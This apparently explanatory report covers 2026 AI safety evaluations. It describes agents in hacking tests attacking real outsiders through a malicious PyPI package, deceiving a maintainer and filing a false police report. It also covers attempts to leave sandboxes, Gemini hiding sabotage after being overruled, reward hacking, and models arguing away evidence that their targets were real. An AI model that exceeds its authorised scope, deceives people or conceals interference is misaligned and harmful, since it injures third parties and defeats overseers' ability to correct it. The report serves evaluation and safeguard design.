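A second difficulty is that the other models have to continue a transcript that presents somebody else's reasoning as their own, so they may carry on with a plan they would never have formed. Anthropic tested how strongly earlier steps can influence a model by inserting a reminder of the permitted scope into Mythos 5's PyPI transcript. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, and in 40% when three of its own steps came between the reminder and the decision. Anthropic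 calls this a "momentum effect".

The borrowed history can also bias the results in the other direction. Its reasoning is typical of Mythos 5, and another model may detect the flaws in the argument for attacking a stranger because it would not have produced that argument itself. The 0 to 13% would then understate how often those models attack after producing their own arguments for doing so. AISI's compaction summary may lessen this problem by removing most of the original wording, but it still includes the conclusions.

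Sometimes an evaluator wants to study how a model responds to the history it inherits. In one of its sabotage tests, which it calls a "continuation evaluation", AISI places a model in a context where earlier reasoning and actions already show an intent to sabotage, to see whether the model will join in. Working agents do face this situation, since they continue from summaries and read one another's notes, as AISI's agents did in July.

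### Simulations from the start

A simulation lets each model create its own history. In Anthropic's version, a language model called the *auditor* simulates everything outside the agent by writing the replies to commands, the contents of websites and the messages from other people. (Anthropic has published a simpler version of the software, called Petri.) The agent gets a capture-the-flag task whose only solution lies outside the stated scope. It then has chances to publish malicious packages, attack other people's services or deceive a code reviewer.

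Anthropic counted a run if the model took at least one *severely harmful action*, meaning faking an identity, planting a malicious file or package, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's systems. It reports 150 runs, apparently for each model. A second scenario gave an agent ordinary software, data and machine-learning tasks that it could not complete without probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

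| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking task | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Each model had 150 runs in the hacking task. The 95% interval for Mythos 5 is about 75 to 87%, far above every other model's. The intervals for Opus 5 (24 to 39%) and Mythos 5.1 (26 to 41%) overlap almost completely, so the test gives no reason to prefer either. These intervals account only for chance, not for the effect of the auditor, which actively tries to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic expects the auditor to produce higher rates than a fixed environment would.

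Anthropic describes Mythos 5 in its post as the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but its figures are higher for Sonnet 4.6 (70%) than for Mythos 5 (59%). Mythos 5 stands out in the hacking task but resembles Anthropic's older models in the other work.

Anthropic also built a simplified copy of the attack on Hugging Face, with easy exploits so that it would measure willingness more than skill. None of the eight models in the table carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to *reward hack* (earn a good score by cheating) did in 38% of runs. Like the other hacking task, this one had no honest solution, so an impossible task does not by itself make these eight models attack. However, a run counted as an attack only if the agent completed one particular chain of break-ins, while any of several harmful actions counted in the other task.

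AISI ran its own simulations on OpenAI's models, including a test with simulated maintainers of open-source projects, which Socket describes in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off, a pre-release GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had requested in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The July runs had recorded no such attack by GPT-5.6 Sol, but the 6.3% result is direct evidence that it can behave this way too.

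In one of the alignment evaluations where it rated Astra above GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its internal use of Codex, its coding agent. It found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol (34 and 73, according to Socket). Astra's rate was one flag in about 1,600 tasks, hundreds of times lower than AISI's 29.2%. Much of the gap is due to the difference in tasks. OpenAI's were ordinary work, in which an agent rarely has a reason to attack anyone, so its result is closer to a base rate for that kind of work, while AISI's is closer to the chance of an attack once the agent is in a situation that invites one.

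The Indian Express reported that in AISI's October simulations, GPT-6 Astra and other models justified their unsanctioned actions with the same kind of faulty reasoning as Mythos 5. But AISI found such reasoning more often in Mythos 5 than in Anthropic's less capable models. All of AISI's scenarios were hacking tests, so the finding may not carry over to other kinds of work.

### What the tests look for

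Some simulations are designed to find failures, and the failure rates they produce need even more caution. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for covert sabotage, help with fraud, dishonest labelling of data and attempts to steer people into disclosing confidential information. They invented situations in which an agent could do harm, ran models through them, read the transcripts and developed the scenarios that led to alarming behaviour. They then ran each scenario they settled on 20 times on each of 12 models.

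In one scenario, an AI research agent has objected to an experiment and its managers have overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed the interference in 11. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 concealed its interference once, and the other ten models never did. Many of them intervened without permission but told the team. The distinction between hidden and open interference is also useful for the hacking cases, because an agent that announces an unauthorised step gives people a chance to reverse it.

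Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these figures. They developed the scenario largely on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and a slightly different story might have elicited the behaviour from another model. This is the same selection effect as in replays, except that the evaluator has chosen the scenario instead of the moment. The sample is also small, so a model with no hidden sabotage in 20 runs could still have a long-run rate of 16%. The search does establish that the behaviour exists and recurs, which is enough for a developer to start working on it.

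### What an impossible task adds

If a capture-the-flag task has no solution in scope, every agent that keeps working eventually has to choose between giving up and going out of scope. In the product above, the chance of reaching a decision point is then close to one. This largely removes the problem that a skilled model and a restrained model can have equally clean records. The task also has a correct answer, which is to stop and report that it cannot be done.

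Before its incidents, Anthropic had never run such a test on a hacking exercise with signs of both simulation and reality, and it had no warning from its earlier tests. In the assessment it published with Mythos 5, Anthropic described the model's behaviour as "roughly comparable" to that of Opus 4.8, but in the new hacking simulation Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about twice as often. Anthropic now includes these scenarios in its standard pre-release testing.

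The agent needs a practical way to choose the correct answer. Anthropic replayed its research model from the moment it discovered that its target was gone, this time telling it that it could end the task with a command, without penalty, if the environment had failed. The model gave up within four steps in every replay. When Anthropic restarted it from a later point, where it had been debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten steps in only 40% of replays. An impossible task without an exit therefore mixes the willingness to attack with the lack of anything else to do. An evaluator could run the task with and without an exit and report the difference.

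The rates from this design apply only to agents that are stuck. Anthropic does not know how often agents doing real work face an impossible task or unclear permission, so the 82% cannot be used to forecast their behavior. AISI's July runs don't provide that frequency either, because some had a working solution and others had faulty instructions.

### How realism changes the result

A model that suspects it is in a simulation may behave better than it would with real people, because somebody is probably judging its conduct, or worse, because nobody can get hurt. Hacking exercises make this problem harder to avoid because the agent knows, often from its instructions, that its hacking is being tested. The simulation still has to convince the agent that the bystanders are real and that its treatment of them is not being tested.

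Anthropic's simulations did not manage this reliably. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model expressed the belief that at least part of the setting was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it treated the infrastructure as real but the people as bots or actors. It was right about the people in all of these runs, and it may have recognized this from their messages, which a language model had written.

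The 82% might therefore overstate what Mythos 5 would do to people it believed were real. The harmful runs should still count, though, because Mythos 5 gave the same excuse on the real internet while it published its package on PyPI. Whether or not it believed the excuse, its readiness to decide that strangers are fake and treat them accordingly is evidence that it could harm real people.

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had lower rates for two reasons. First, they concluded less often that they were in a simulation. That conclusion was correct in this test, so they may have reasoned more carefully or may have missed the clues. Second, when they did reach that conclusion, they took severe actions less often. The second reason is better evidence of restraint, because the models held back even when they thought nobody was at risk.

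XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about why newer models did better. One explanation is improved training. The other is that newer models recognise an evaluation and hold back. If the second is right, the rates of about 30% understate live behaviour. So a simulated rate is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the real one.

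Counting how often a model mentions that it might be in a test helps only a little. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 12 of its 20 runs, more than any other model. It hid its sabotage in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, too small a difference to show that suspicion made its behavior better or worse. A model may also suspect a test without writing that down.

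AISI's earlier work on alignment tests offers a way to find out what gives a simulation away. AISI took summaries of real jobs its staff had given to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and ran them through its simulated environment. Models could not reliably distinguish the results from the originals, so the environment was convincing. The tasks gave the alignment tests away, and better imitation websites would do little about that. A hacking task that cannot be solved, with a stranger's software project within easy reach, may look like a test however realistic the stranger's web page is.

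## Did the model believe that its targets were real?

When AISI disclosed its case in August, it could not say at what point the agent had understood that its actions were real, and it called its evidence so far "a mixed picture". The technical report, in a passage that Willison quoted, leaves it equally unclear how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people. Experiments by AISI and Anthropic have since made some answers much less plausible. They also suggest that a model can believe something in one sense but not in another.

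### What "believed" can mean

An electrician who believes a wire is dead will write that in the job notes, say it to a colleague who asks, and touch the wire. What a person writes, says and does usually reflects the same belief, but in a model the three often don't match, so researchers have to examine each one.

What the model wrote while it worked is the easiest evidence to examine. But this reasoning text is incomplete, and a sentence in it may be there to justify the next step rather than to report what the model believed.

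Researchers can also ask the model whether it believed its targets were real. They cut the transcript at some point, insert a question and read the reply, which comes from a copy of the model with the same history up to that point. The replies can differ a lot from what the model wrote unprompted. In simulated hacking tests by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of runs, but when they asked it what the exercise was for, it identified one 45% of the time. Replies can also depend on how the question is worded. Anthropic found that models often answered "What's going on?" differently from "Are you connected to the real internet?"

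An agent's actions are evidence that it believed what its plan required to be true. The agent in AISI's test attacked a developer's software because it expected a machine inside the range to install it. That plan makes sense only if the software has some connection with the exercise, but the developer could still be real. Most of the agent's deception would also have made sense whether its target was a real person or a convincing fictional character.

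Finally, Anthropic measured activity inside the model. One of its tools, a natural language autoencoder, converts a pattern of internal activity into a paragraph of English. Another scores how closely the activity resembles what usually comes before a given word. Either might reveal a view the model never wrote down, but the first tool's paragraphs can contain fabricated details, and the second produces only single words.

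The word "real" is also ambiguous. An agent on GitHub can have separate beliefs about whether the site is genuine, whether the person behind an account is outside the exercise, and whether it may attack that person. When Anthropic questioned Claude Opus 4.7 at various points in its attack on a company, it correctly said 89% of the time that the company was real, but wrongly said 75% of the time that it was authorised to be in the company's system. It thought the most likely explanation was that the company had an arrangement with the organisers of the exercise.

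### Four readings of an attack

An agent that attacks a stranger may have made a *sincere mistake*, reading the evidence as well as it could but reaching the wrong conclusion. It may have acted in *unresolved doubt*, without settling whether the target was real. It may have used *motivated reasoning*, accepting whichever conclusion allowed it to continue the task. Or it may have acted in *knowing disregard*, attacking a target it believed was a real outsider.

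| Reading | What should happen when the agent gets clear evidence that the target is a stranger | What else to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere mistake | It stops | A fresh copy with the same information makes the same mistake |
| Unresolved doubt | It stops, or at least checks | Its answers vary, and it prefers steps that work either way |
| Motivated reasoning | It finds another reason to continue, unless the evidence leaves no room for one | It reads the same evidence differently when the task depends on the answer |
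| Knowing disregard | It continues, having learned nothing new | It admits in some settings what it denies in others |

No single sign can establish whether an agent believed its targets were real. An agent might continue after a clear warning because it distrusts the warning, for example, and contradictory answers could come from doubt or from concealment. An agent's belief can also change during a run that lasts more than a day, so any claim about what it believed needs to specify when.

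### What the model wrote about its targets

According to iTnews, the Mythos 5 agent in AISI's test at one point judged that GitHub was more likely "genuinely real" than not. It then treated the two developers as part of the exercise.

These two views are compatible, because an evaluator could open an account on the real GitHub for an invented employee, and might well do so in an ambitious exercise. But an agent that accepts that the site is real should start by assuming that any given user is unconnected to the test, since nearly all of them are. It needs good evidence before it treats a user as part of the test. This agent had only a word match that its own search had produced and network records that fitted almost anyone.

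Replays of the run show the same split. In one that Järviniemi and colleagues quote, Mythos 5 considered hiding instructions for an AI tool in a public discussion. It noted that a real user was active there and told itself to be careful, but thought the set-up was "presumably staged", and this doubt did not change its plan.

When the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly whether the maintainer was real, it gave many arguments that he was not, and they listed 15 kinds that they considered clearly invalid. The most common was based on the settings file for an AI coding assistant, which appeared in 90% of its answers, followed by the network records in 86% and the maintainer's public mention of AI tools in 83%. In 2% of its answers, the model cited its own bug report or pull request as a sign that the exercise's designers were involved.

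Several of the arguments are circular. In about a third of its answers, Mythos 5 reasoned that the exercise must have a solution, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. This assumes that attacking him was the solution. In 17%, it argued that no legitimate exercise would authorise an attack on a third party, so the maintainer could not be a third party. The model evidently treated attacking strangers as unacceptable in its reasoning. That should have been a reason to leave the maintainer alone, but the model used it as evidence about who he was.

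The transcript of the PyPI run has more evidence of indifference. Anthropic found five places where Mythos 5 encountered a sign that the internet was real and noted that its next step would work either way. None of these came while it was considering a harmful action, so they are weak evidence about the attack itself. Mythos 5 also never systematically tested whether the internet was real. The internal research model used roughly 50,000 tokens (word fragments) on tests and deliberation after it lost its target, but still reached the wrong answer.

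### How compaction turns a guess into a premise

An agent might write that a developer is probably a character in the exercise, and give two reasons. When the transcript is compacted, the summary has to contain the plan, the accounts and the next step. The "probably" and the reasons take up room and don't help with the next step, so they are easy to drop, which leaves only a label such as "persona".

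The agent then reads the label as part of its own notes. It has no reason to question the label and interprets later events to fit it, so it takes a slow reply from the developer as the behaviour of a scripted character. The plan carried into the next summary assumes at every step that the developer is fictional, although the agent never had to decide that he was.

Anthropic measured something like this in the PyPI run, which contained two compactions. It paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model had committed to publishing the malicious package, around its 70th action, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of answers. By action 250 the figure was about 15%. After the first compaction, near action 870, it fell almost to zero and stayed there while the model published the package. After the second,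 near action 1,690, it jumped to about 40% and then settled around 30%.

Compaction can therefore weaken a model's belief in a false premise as well as strengthen it, presumably depending on what the summary keeps. The abrupt changes are hard to attribute to new evidence about the internet. They also make it hard to say what "the model" believed during the run, since its answer depended heavily on how the software had last rewritten its memory.

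In AISI's case, the misleading labels were not needed to keep the attack going. Järviniemi and colleagues replaced words such as "persona" and "sim" in the summary with neutral and accurate ones before running any of their experiments, and Mythos 5 still carried on with the attack. The labels may have mattered earlier, but all these experiments begin after the agent had posted its false bug report, so they can't show whether a more careful record would have stopped it from choosing the maintainer as a target.

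### What happened when researchers corrected the record

After removing the misleading words, Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 16 edits that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the agent was on the real internet. They inserted different subsets of these edits, from none to all 16, into the summary as if the agent had discovered the information earlier. The agent then had 50 turns to continue its task, with a simulator supplying the replies. A run counted as a continued attack if the agent harmed the maintainer, tried to, or prepared to.

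| Summary given to Mythos 5 | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 14 edits, in steps of two | 25 at each of eight levels | The attack rate did not fall as edits were added |
| 16 edits | 25 | 25 continued the attack |
| 16 edits and a section stating "DO NOT ATTACK" | 25 | 3 continued the attack |

The model attacked in all 25 runs with all 16 edits, so the true attack rate under those edits is probably at least 89% (the one-sided 95% bound). The three attacks in the last row are compatible with a true rate between about 4% and 30%.

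In separate trials, the researchers gave Mythos 5 the same summaries and asked about the attack instead of letting it continue. With about four edits, it began to say more often than not that attacking was out of scope and would harm a real person. When it was allowed to continue the attack, its conduct did not follow the evidence in this way.

Mythos 5 agreed that the attack would be harmful and carried it out in separate trials, though both started from the same summary. Some reports have made this sound like a single sequence of events. The Indian Express, for instance, wrote that the model agreed an attack would be harmful and "subsequently" went ahead. The experiment shows that Mythos 5 could work out that the attack was harmful when asked, but not that it had this thought while attacking. Often it apparently did not. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the attacking runs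 contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

The size of the gap also depends on which question the models are asked. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said a real person would be harmed. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three of the six still showed a clear gap: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Asking about harm may itself prompt a model to consider something it otherwise would not have.

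The agent attacked 25 times out of 25, which is hard to reconcile with a sincere mistake. If it attacked only because it thought the maintainer was fictional, it should have stopped, or at least hesitated, when it read in its own notes that he was real. The notes still contained the plan and a record of the attack so far, so a mistaken agent might sometimes have resolved the contradiction in favour of the plan, but this agent did so every time.

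The idea that the agent knew the maintainer was real and continued anyway doesn't fit well either. If the maintainer had no connection with the exercise, compromising his software probably would not have helped the agent get the flag. An agent that accepted this and cared only about the flag would have looked for a better target. It makes more sense that the agent continued if it did not accept the correction or did not work out what the correction meant for its plan.

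Anthropic's experiments on the PyPI run gave partly similar results. Anthropic added signs that the target was real, such as genuine certificate details, to what Mythos 5 saw just before it settled on its plan. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, while its rate of actions outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. But when Anthropic added an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22% of those replays, it searched for a simulated place to upload the package instead.

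This last result is the best evidence that Mythos 5 took any account of whether its targets were real. An agent that didn't care about this would have ignored the extra line, and one trying to avoid harm would also have responded to the weaker signs, which had already led Mythos 5 to write that the target might be real. The pattern fits an agent that carries on as long as it can explain away the evidence.

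Evidence about permission changed Opus 4.7's behaviour far more than evidence that the company was real. When Anthropic replayed the model's discovery of the real company, the model accessed or attacked the company's site in 69% of replays. A registration record showing that the business was years old made almost no difference (67%), which is unsurprising, since the model already accepted that the company was real. A notice on the site that access was not permitted reduced the figure to 23%, mostly harmless reading of pages, and a direct prohibition in the instructions reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7 was mistaken about its authority, but it raised the question in only 1.5% of replays. When researchers asked who had granted the authority, it conceded every time that nobody had.

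### The same evidence out of context

If Mythos 5 could not tell a real website from a copy, its mistake in the PyPI run would be easier to excuse. To test this, Anthropic showed fresh instances of Mythos 5 the outputs that the agent had received during the run, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether each looked like it came from a real system or a simulated one. The fresh instances called 79% of the outputs real.

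In the original run, the model clearly treated incoming evidence as a sign that it was on the real internet only three times, which Anthropic reports as about 1% of actions. That percentage presumably refers to a smaller set, since three of nearly 1,900 actions would be 0.2%. The model described 72% of the outputs as part of the simulation and took no position on the other 27%.

The contrast shows that the model could recognise the evidence, but the gap between 79% and 1% overstates its bias. The fresh instances had to answer a question that the original agent was free to ignore. The agent also had information that they lacked, including a statement in its prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The statement was false, but it was reasonable for the agent to take it into account.

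A similar test on the internal research model gives a fairer comparison because Anthropic limited it to the period when that model was debating whether the internet was real. Fresh instances judged 66% of the evidence to be real, compared with 31% in the original reasoning. This gap is large, though much smaller than the one for Mythos 5. The research model was also more candid in follow-up questions. It admitted to at least some bias every time, and in 28% of its answers it changed its mind and concluded that the internet was real.

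A strong and sincere prior belief could explain part of this. Suppose an agent trusts its prompt so much that it puts the chance that it is on the real internet at only 1%. It then sees a certificate that is ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. By Bayes' rule, the odds go from 1:99 to 10:99, and the chance rises to 9%. A second independent sign of the same strength would raise it to about 50%, and a third to 91%. A sincere agent may therefore start out wrong, but it should move towards the truth as the signs accumulate, whereas Mythos 5's answers moved away from it.

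The signs that the targets were real were not fully independent, because a perfect replica of the internet would pass every check. An agent that believes it is in such a replica can keep believing it whatever it sees, as the research model did for several hundred actions. But the agent should also consider how unlikely this is, since nobody is known to have built such a replica and an open connection is a much simpler explanation.

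Anthropic changed its diagnosis because of these results. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures and said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September it defined the problem as two failures of the models. *Biased reasoning* is interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify the model's own actions, and *recklessness* is a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Opus 4.7 was reckless without being biased about what was real.

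The new diagnosis mostly adds to the old one. Anthropic still thinks the incidents would not have happened if somebody had closed the internet connection. But it no longer infers what the models believed from what they wrote, so it no longer suggests that an honest misunderstanding was enough to explain the attacks.

Anthropic found only weak signs that Mythos 5 privately recognized the environment as real while its reasoning called it simulated. In 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where the reasoning did so, the autoencoder translated some of the model's internal activity into a statement that something was real. Some of these statements may not mean much, because "a real payment page" could mean that the page had loaded properly. Words of uncertainty such as "probably" also appeared slightly more often in the model's internal activity when it was calling the environment simulated (at 11.6% of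 positions, against 8.2% in a comparison set). This might reflect unspoken doubt, but Anthropic regards these results as inconclusive on their own. It found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

### Bias, or a habit learned from exercises?

Järviniemi and colleagues' main evidence for motivated reasoning is that every invalid argument on their list supports the same conclusion, that the maintainer was simulated, and this conclusion always allowed the attack to continue. Mythos 5 also produced more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a general lack of ability doesn't explain them well.

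The asymmetry is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer was real and the only possible wrong answer was "not real." A model can also give a bad argument for a true conclusion. The researchers saw no clear examples of this, but such arguments are easier to overlook because there is no wrong answer to alert the reader. The comparison between models has a related problem. A model that correctly answers "real" has little reason to argue the opposite, so the number of invalid arguments partly measures how often each model got the answer wrong.

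Training could also produce one-sided errors in a model that has no motive to make them. A model trained on many hacking exercises, in which the companies are invented and every machine it can reach is a fair target, might learn to treat whatever it meets in an exercise as part of it. That habit would produce Mythos 5's mistake about the maintainer. It would also produce Opus 4.7's, because a model that treats everything it can reach as in scope would attack even a company it knows to be real.

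A little direct evidence suggests that Mythos 5 could have picked up such a habit. Anthropic searched its training records and found episodes in which the model called reckless or dishonest behaviour acceptable because the setting was simulated. These made up about one in 4,000 of Mythos 5's reinforcement-learning episodes and were concentrated in tasks that involved operating imitation websites and applications. Some of those tasks had faults that made the intended solution unavailable, so the model was stuck, as it later was in the incidents. In training, however, the model was right when it said the website was fake.

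Anthropic doesn't regard this as the root cause, and says it has not found one. Milder biased reasoning, such as finding a loophole in an instruction, fell from 3.4% to 2.0% of episodes over Mythos 5's training. We would expect it to rise if training had directly rewarded it. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training did favour models that draw whatever conclusion helps to complete the task, but they admit their evidence is indirect because they can't access the training data.

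A general habit can't be the whole explanation. The fresh instances in the 79% test had the same training as the agent in the run but read the evidence correctly, so something in the agent's situation must at least have activated the habit. Being in a hacking exercise might have done so. It's harder to see how a habit would explain why the share of answers admitting possible harm rose from 13% to 27% when Anthropic told Mythos 5 that its answer was a private note that the operators would not read.

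The model's response to being challenged also suggests that it had a motive for doubting that its targets were real. In the PyPI run, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. Anthropic pointed out that the model had said it would not act against a real target, and asked why it was going ahead. The model replied that 5% had been a "lazy hedge" and lowered its estimate to 1 or 2%, although it had received no new evidence. When Anthropic asked this question in all the cases where the model had admitted some chance of harm, the model withdrew the admission 56% of the time.

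An experiment could separate habit from motive more cleanly by rewarding the agent for recognizing real systems. For example, an evaluator could ask it to identify which systems on a network belong to real outsiders and score it on how many it finds. An agent acting from habit would keep calling real systems simulated and lose points. If its bias depended on what the task required, it should shrink or reverse.

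Until then, motivated reasoning is the best description of how Mythos 5 behaved, as long as the phrase doesn't imply that the model consciously wanted to deceive itself. Its conclusions followed the needs of the task more closely than the evidence. This may be a habit it learned in training, which could have preserved a convenient assumption because it let the model finish tasks.

It is less clear that Mythos 5 is unusual in this. It gave more invalid arguments than any other model in AISI's tests, but those tests were built around a Mythos 5 transcript. In 12 other scenarios, Anthropic scored its models for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, which was slightly better than Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 but much worse than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which averaged less than 2.

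### Does it matter what the model believed?

Mythos 5 sent malicious code to the maintainer and entered the security vendor's database. The harm to both is the same whether or not the model believed they were real.

What the model believed affects who has to put things right. Nobody is going to punish Mythos 5, so blaming it mostly means deciding that its training is at fault. If an agent makes a sincere mistake because its instructions falsely rule out internet access, the fault lies mainly with whoever wrote the instructions. Motivated reasoning and knowing disregard both suggest a problem with the training, which is the developer's responsibility. People don't usually accept a convenient belief as a full excuse, even if it is sincere. A driver who talks himself into thinking that a road is closed to traffic is still responsible for the crash, because he had good reason to look.

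Whether a model believed its targets were real matters most for predicting what it will do in ordinary use. An agent that attacks only what it sincerely and competently judges to be fictional should be fairly safe when working for real customers. But a model may mistake real work for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues note that OpenAI found signs of simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. Most such cases may be harmless, since the mistake matters only if the agent is doing something dangerous. They are still one reason the researchers advise evaluators to count an attack in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure, even if the model called the test fake.

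Which remedy is likely to work also depends on whether the model made a sincere mistake or engaged in motivated reasoning. Clear labels on real systems would prevent most sincere mistakes. They would do less against motivated reasoning, because the agent may explain the labels away, as Mythos 5 did with all but the most explicit statement. Asking a model in advance whether it would attack a stranger can't replace watching it work, because Mythos 5 gave good answers to such questions in the same circumstances in which it attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. They also warn that if motivated reasoning becomes more common, what models write may become less reliable evidence of what they are doing.

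A model's reasons for stopping are also informative. In 100 simulated scenarios, AISI looked at runs where agents did not complete an attack on an outsider. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. An agent that stops because of practical obstacles may become more dangerous as it gets more capable, whatever it believes about its targets.

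An agent that isn't sure whether its target is real should stop, even if the chance that it's real is small. Let *p* be that chance, *H* the harm of attacking a real target, and *B* the loss from stopping when the target was a simulation. Stopping is better when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, or equivalently when *p* is above *B*/(*B* + *H*). In a hacking exercise, *B* is one failed attempt at a test. If breaking into a stranger's systems is a thousand times worse than that, the agent should stop whenever *p* is above 0.1%.

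Even the lower estimate that Mythos 5 argued itself into was at least ten times higher than this. It wrote that its immediate step was only to register an account, and that it would stop if it met an identity check that looked genuine. This plan would have been reasonable if the model had kept checking whether its target was real, but by the time it published the package, it hardly ever acknowledged that real people might be affected. When Anthropic asked it why it was continuing despite admitting some chance of harm, it stopped or limited its actions in 7% of cases.

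## When should a test have internet access, and with what safeguards?

Evaluators have to decide before a test what the agent can reach, because they can't count on it to recognise people outside the test, or to leave them alone if it does. Open internet access was common in hacking tests until the summer of 2026. AISI, Anthropic and three US agencies now treat it as an exception, but evaluators still have to judge for themselves what justifies it.

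### What a closed test can miss

Attackers can use the internet, so a test without it may make a model look less dangerous than it is. Irregular argues that controlled access is sometimes critical, because a scenario without it is a poor guide to what an attacker could do with the released model. This argument is serious because a developer that underestimates its model may release it with weak safeguards, which could harm far more people than a single test would.

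Some tests also study how agents behave online. AISI wrote in April 2026 that many of its evaluations need services it does not control, for example to see how agents respond to malicious text on web pages or work with code repositories.

An evaluator can easily meet some of these needs offline by installing tools and copying documentation in advance. Contact with other people, such as writing to a software maintainer to see whether he falls for a trick, is much harder to replace, but it is also the use of the internet that an evaluator has least right to allow. AISI gave its July agents access so that they could download tools, and some of the agents used it to deceive people. Realism is therefore a better reason to give agents copies of online material than to give them a live connection.

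Removing internet access may also hinder the most capable models less, because they can write missing tools instead of downloading them. Help Net Security reports that the successful models on AISI's Zero Energy range designed their own experiments and built or repaired their own tools.

Open internet access can also inflate scores on a capability test. An agent may find a published solution, as NIST saw on Cybench, or use an account that another agent left behind, as happened at AISI.

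### People who never agreed to take part

When a company hires people to break into its own network, the two sides agree on terms first. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* lists the usual terms, including the targets, excluded systems and conditions for stopping. Nobody can agree to such terms on behalf of everyone else on the internet. In AISI's case, neither the maintainer nor GitHub had consented to anything.

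Some effects of tests with internet access are irreversible. By the time PyPI removed Mythos 5's malicious package, outside systems had already run it. In other Anthropic tests, an agent sent Philadelphia police a false report of a murder, according to UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests*. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* notes that the report went undetected for 72 days. By then it was too late to undo anything the police had done in response.

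Such incidents are rare, but evaluators run so many simulations that they are likely to see one eventually. Irregular says they occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns into a run. It also says that testing a model before release takes at least thousands of simulations, typically within 48 to 72 hours. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, an evaluator that makes 5,000 runs has a 39% chance of at least one incident, rising to over 99% after ten such rounds of testing. No team can read 5,000 long transcripts in three days, so people alone would probably not notice an incident in time.

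Internet access also puts the evaluator's own information at risk. AISI warned in April that agents might include sensitive information in the requests they send to outside services. An agent in one of AISI's sandboxes had worked out the organisation's name and the identity of a human operator. With an open connection, an agent could send such details to anyone.

### Five levels of access

| Access | Effect on realism | Who could suffer harm outside the test |
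|---|---|---|
| None | The agent has only what it knows, finds in the range or can build | Nobody, unless the isolation fails |
| Tools and documentation installed beforehand | The agent has most of what an attacker would download, if the evaluator thought to include it | Nobody, unless the isolation fails |
| An imitation internet, with copied sites and simulated people | The agent can also try indirect routes, but may notice that the people are artificial | Nobody, unless the isolation fails |
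| A short list of permitted live sites | The agent gets current material from real services | Those services and their users |
| Open access | The agent has nearly everything a real attacker has | Anyone on the internet |

The largest increase in risk comes with the first live site, since only the last two options involve real outsiders by design.

A list of permitted sites also has to limit what the agent can do on each one. Most evaluators would want to include GitHub and PyPI, because programmers get their tools there, but two of the worst attacks of 2026 used those services. An agent that can download files but cannot open accounts, post or upload is much less dangerous. Keeping an internal copy of the files is safer still. However, OpenAI's agents got out through a server that supplied such copies, so evaluators need to test that server along with the rest of the barrier.

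Evaluators can make a more faithful copy of a system they own than of one they don't. In July 2026, before its incident, AISI had an AI attacker look for weaknesses in a separate copy of its own research platform. The copy held no real data, and the findings applied equally to the real platform. Nobody could copy GitHub and its users so faithfully. This matters more for a propensity test, where an agent may behave differently if it suspects the people are invented. In a capability test, an agent with the same suspicion still has every reason to try to get the flag.

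An evaluator that needs a live connection can reduce the risk by using only accounts and machines whose owners have agreed to the test. The company that runs the service would also have to agree, since its terms of use apply even to the evaluator's own accounts.

### What AISI changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the July incident. It committed to tighten controls on internet access, monitor evaluations as they run, and reassess the design of its tests and their environments before resuming them. On 1 October, AISI announced that it had made these changes, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and could now resume most of its evaluations. Some evaluations remained on hold, and AISI described the changes as the first phase of its security work.

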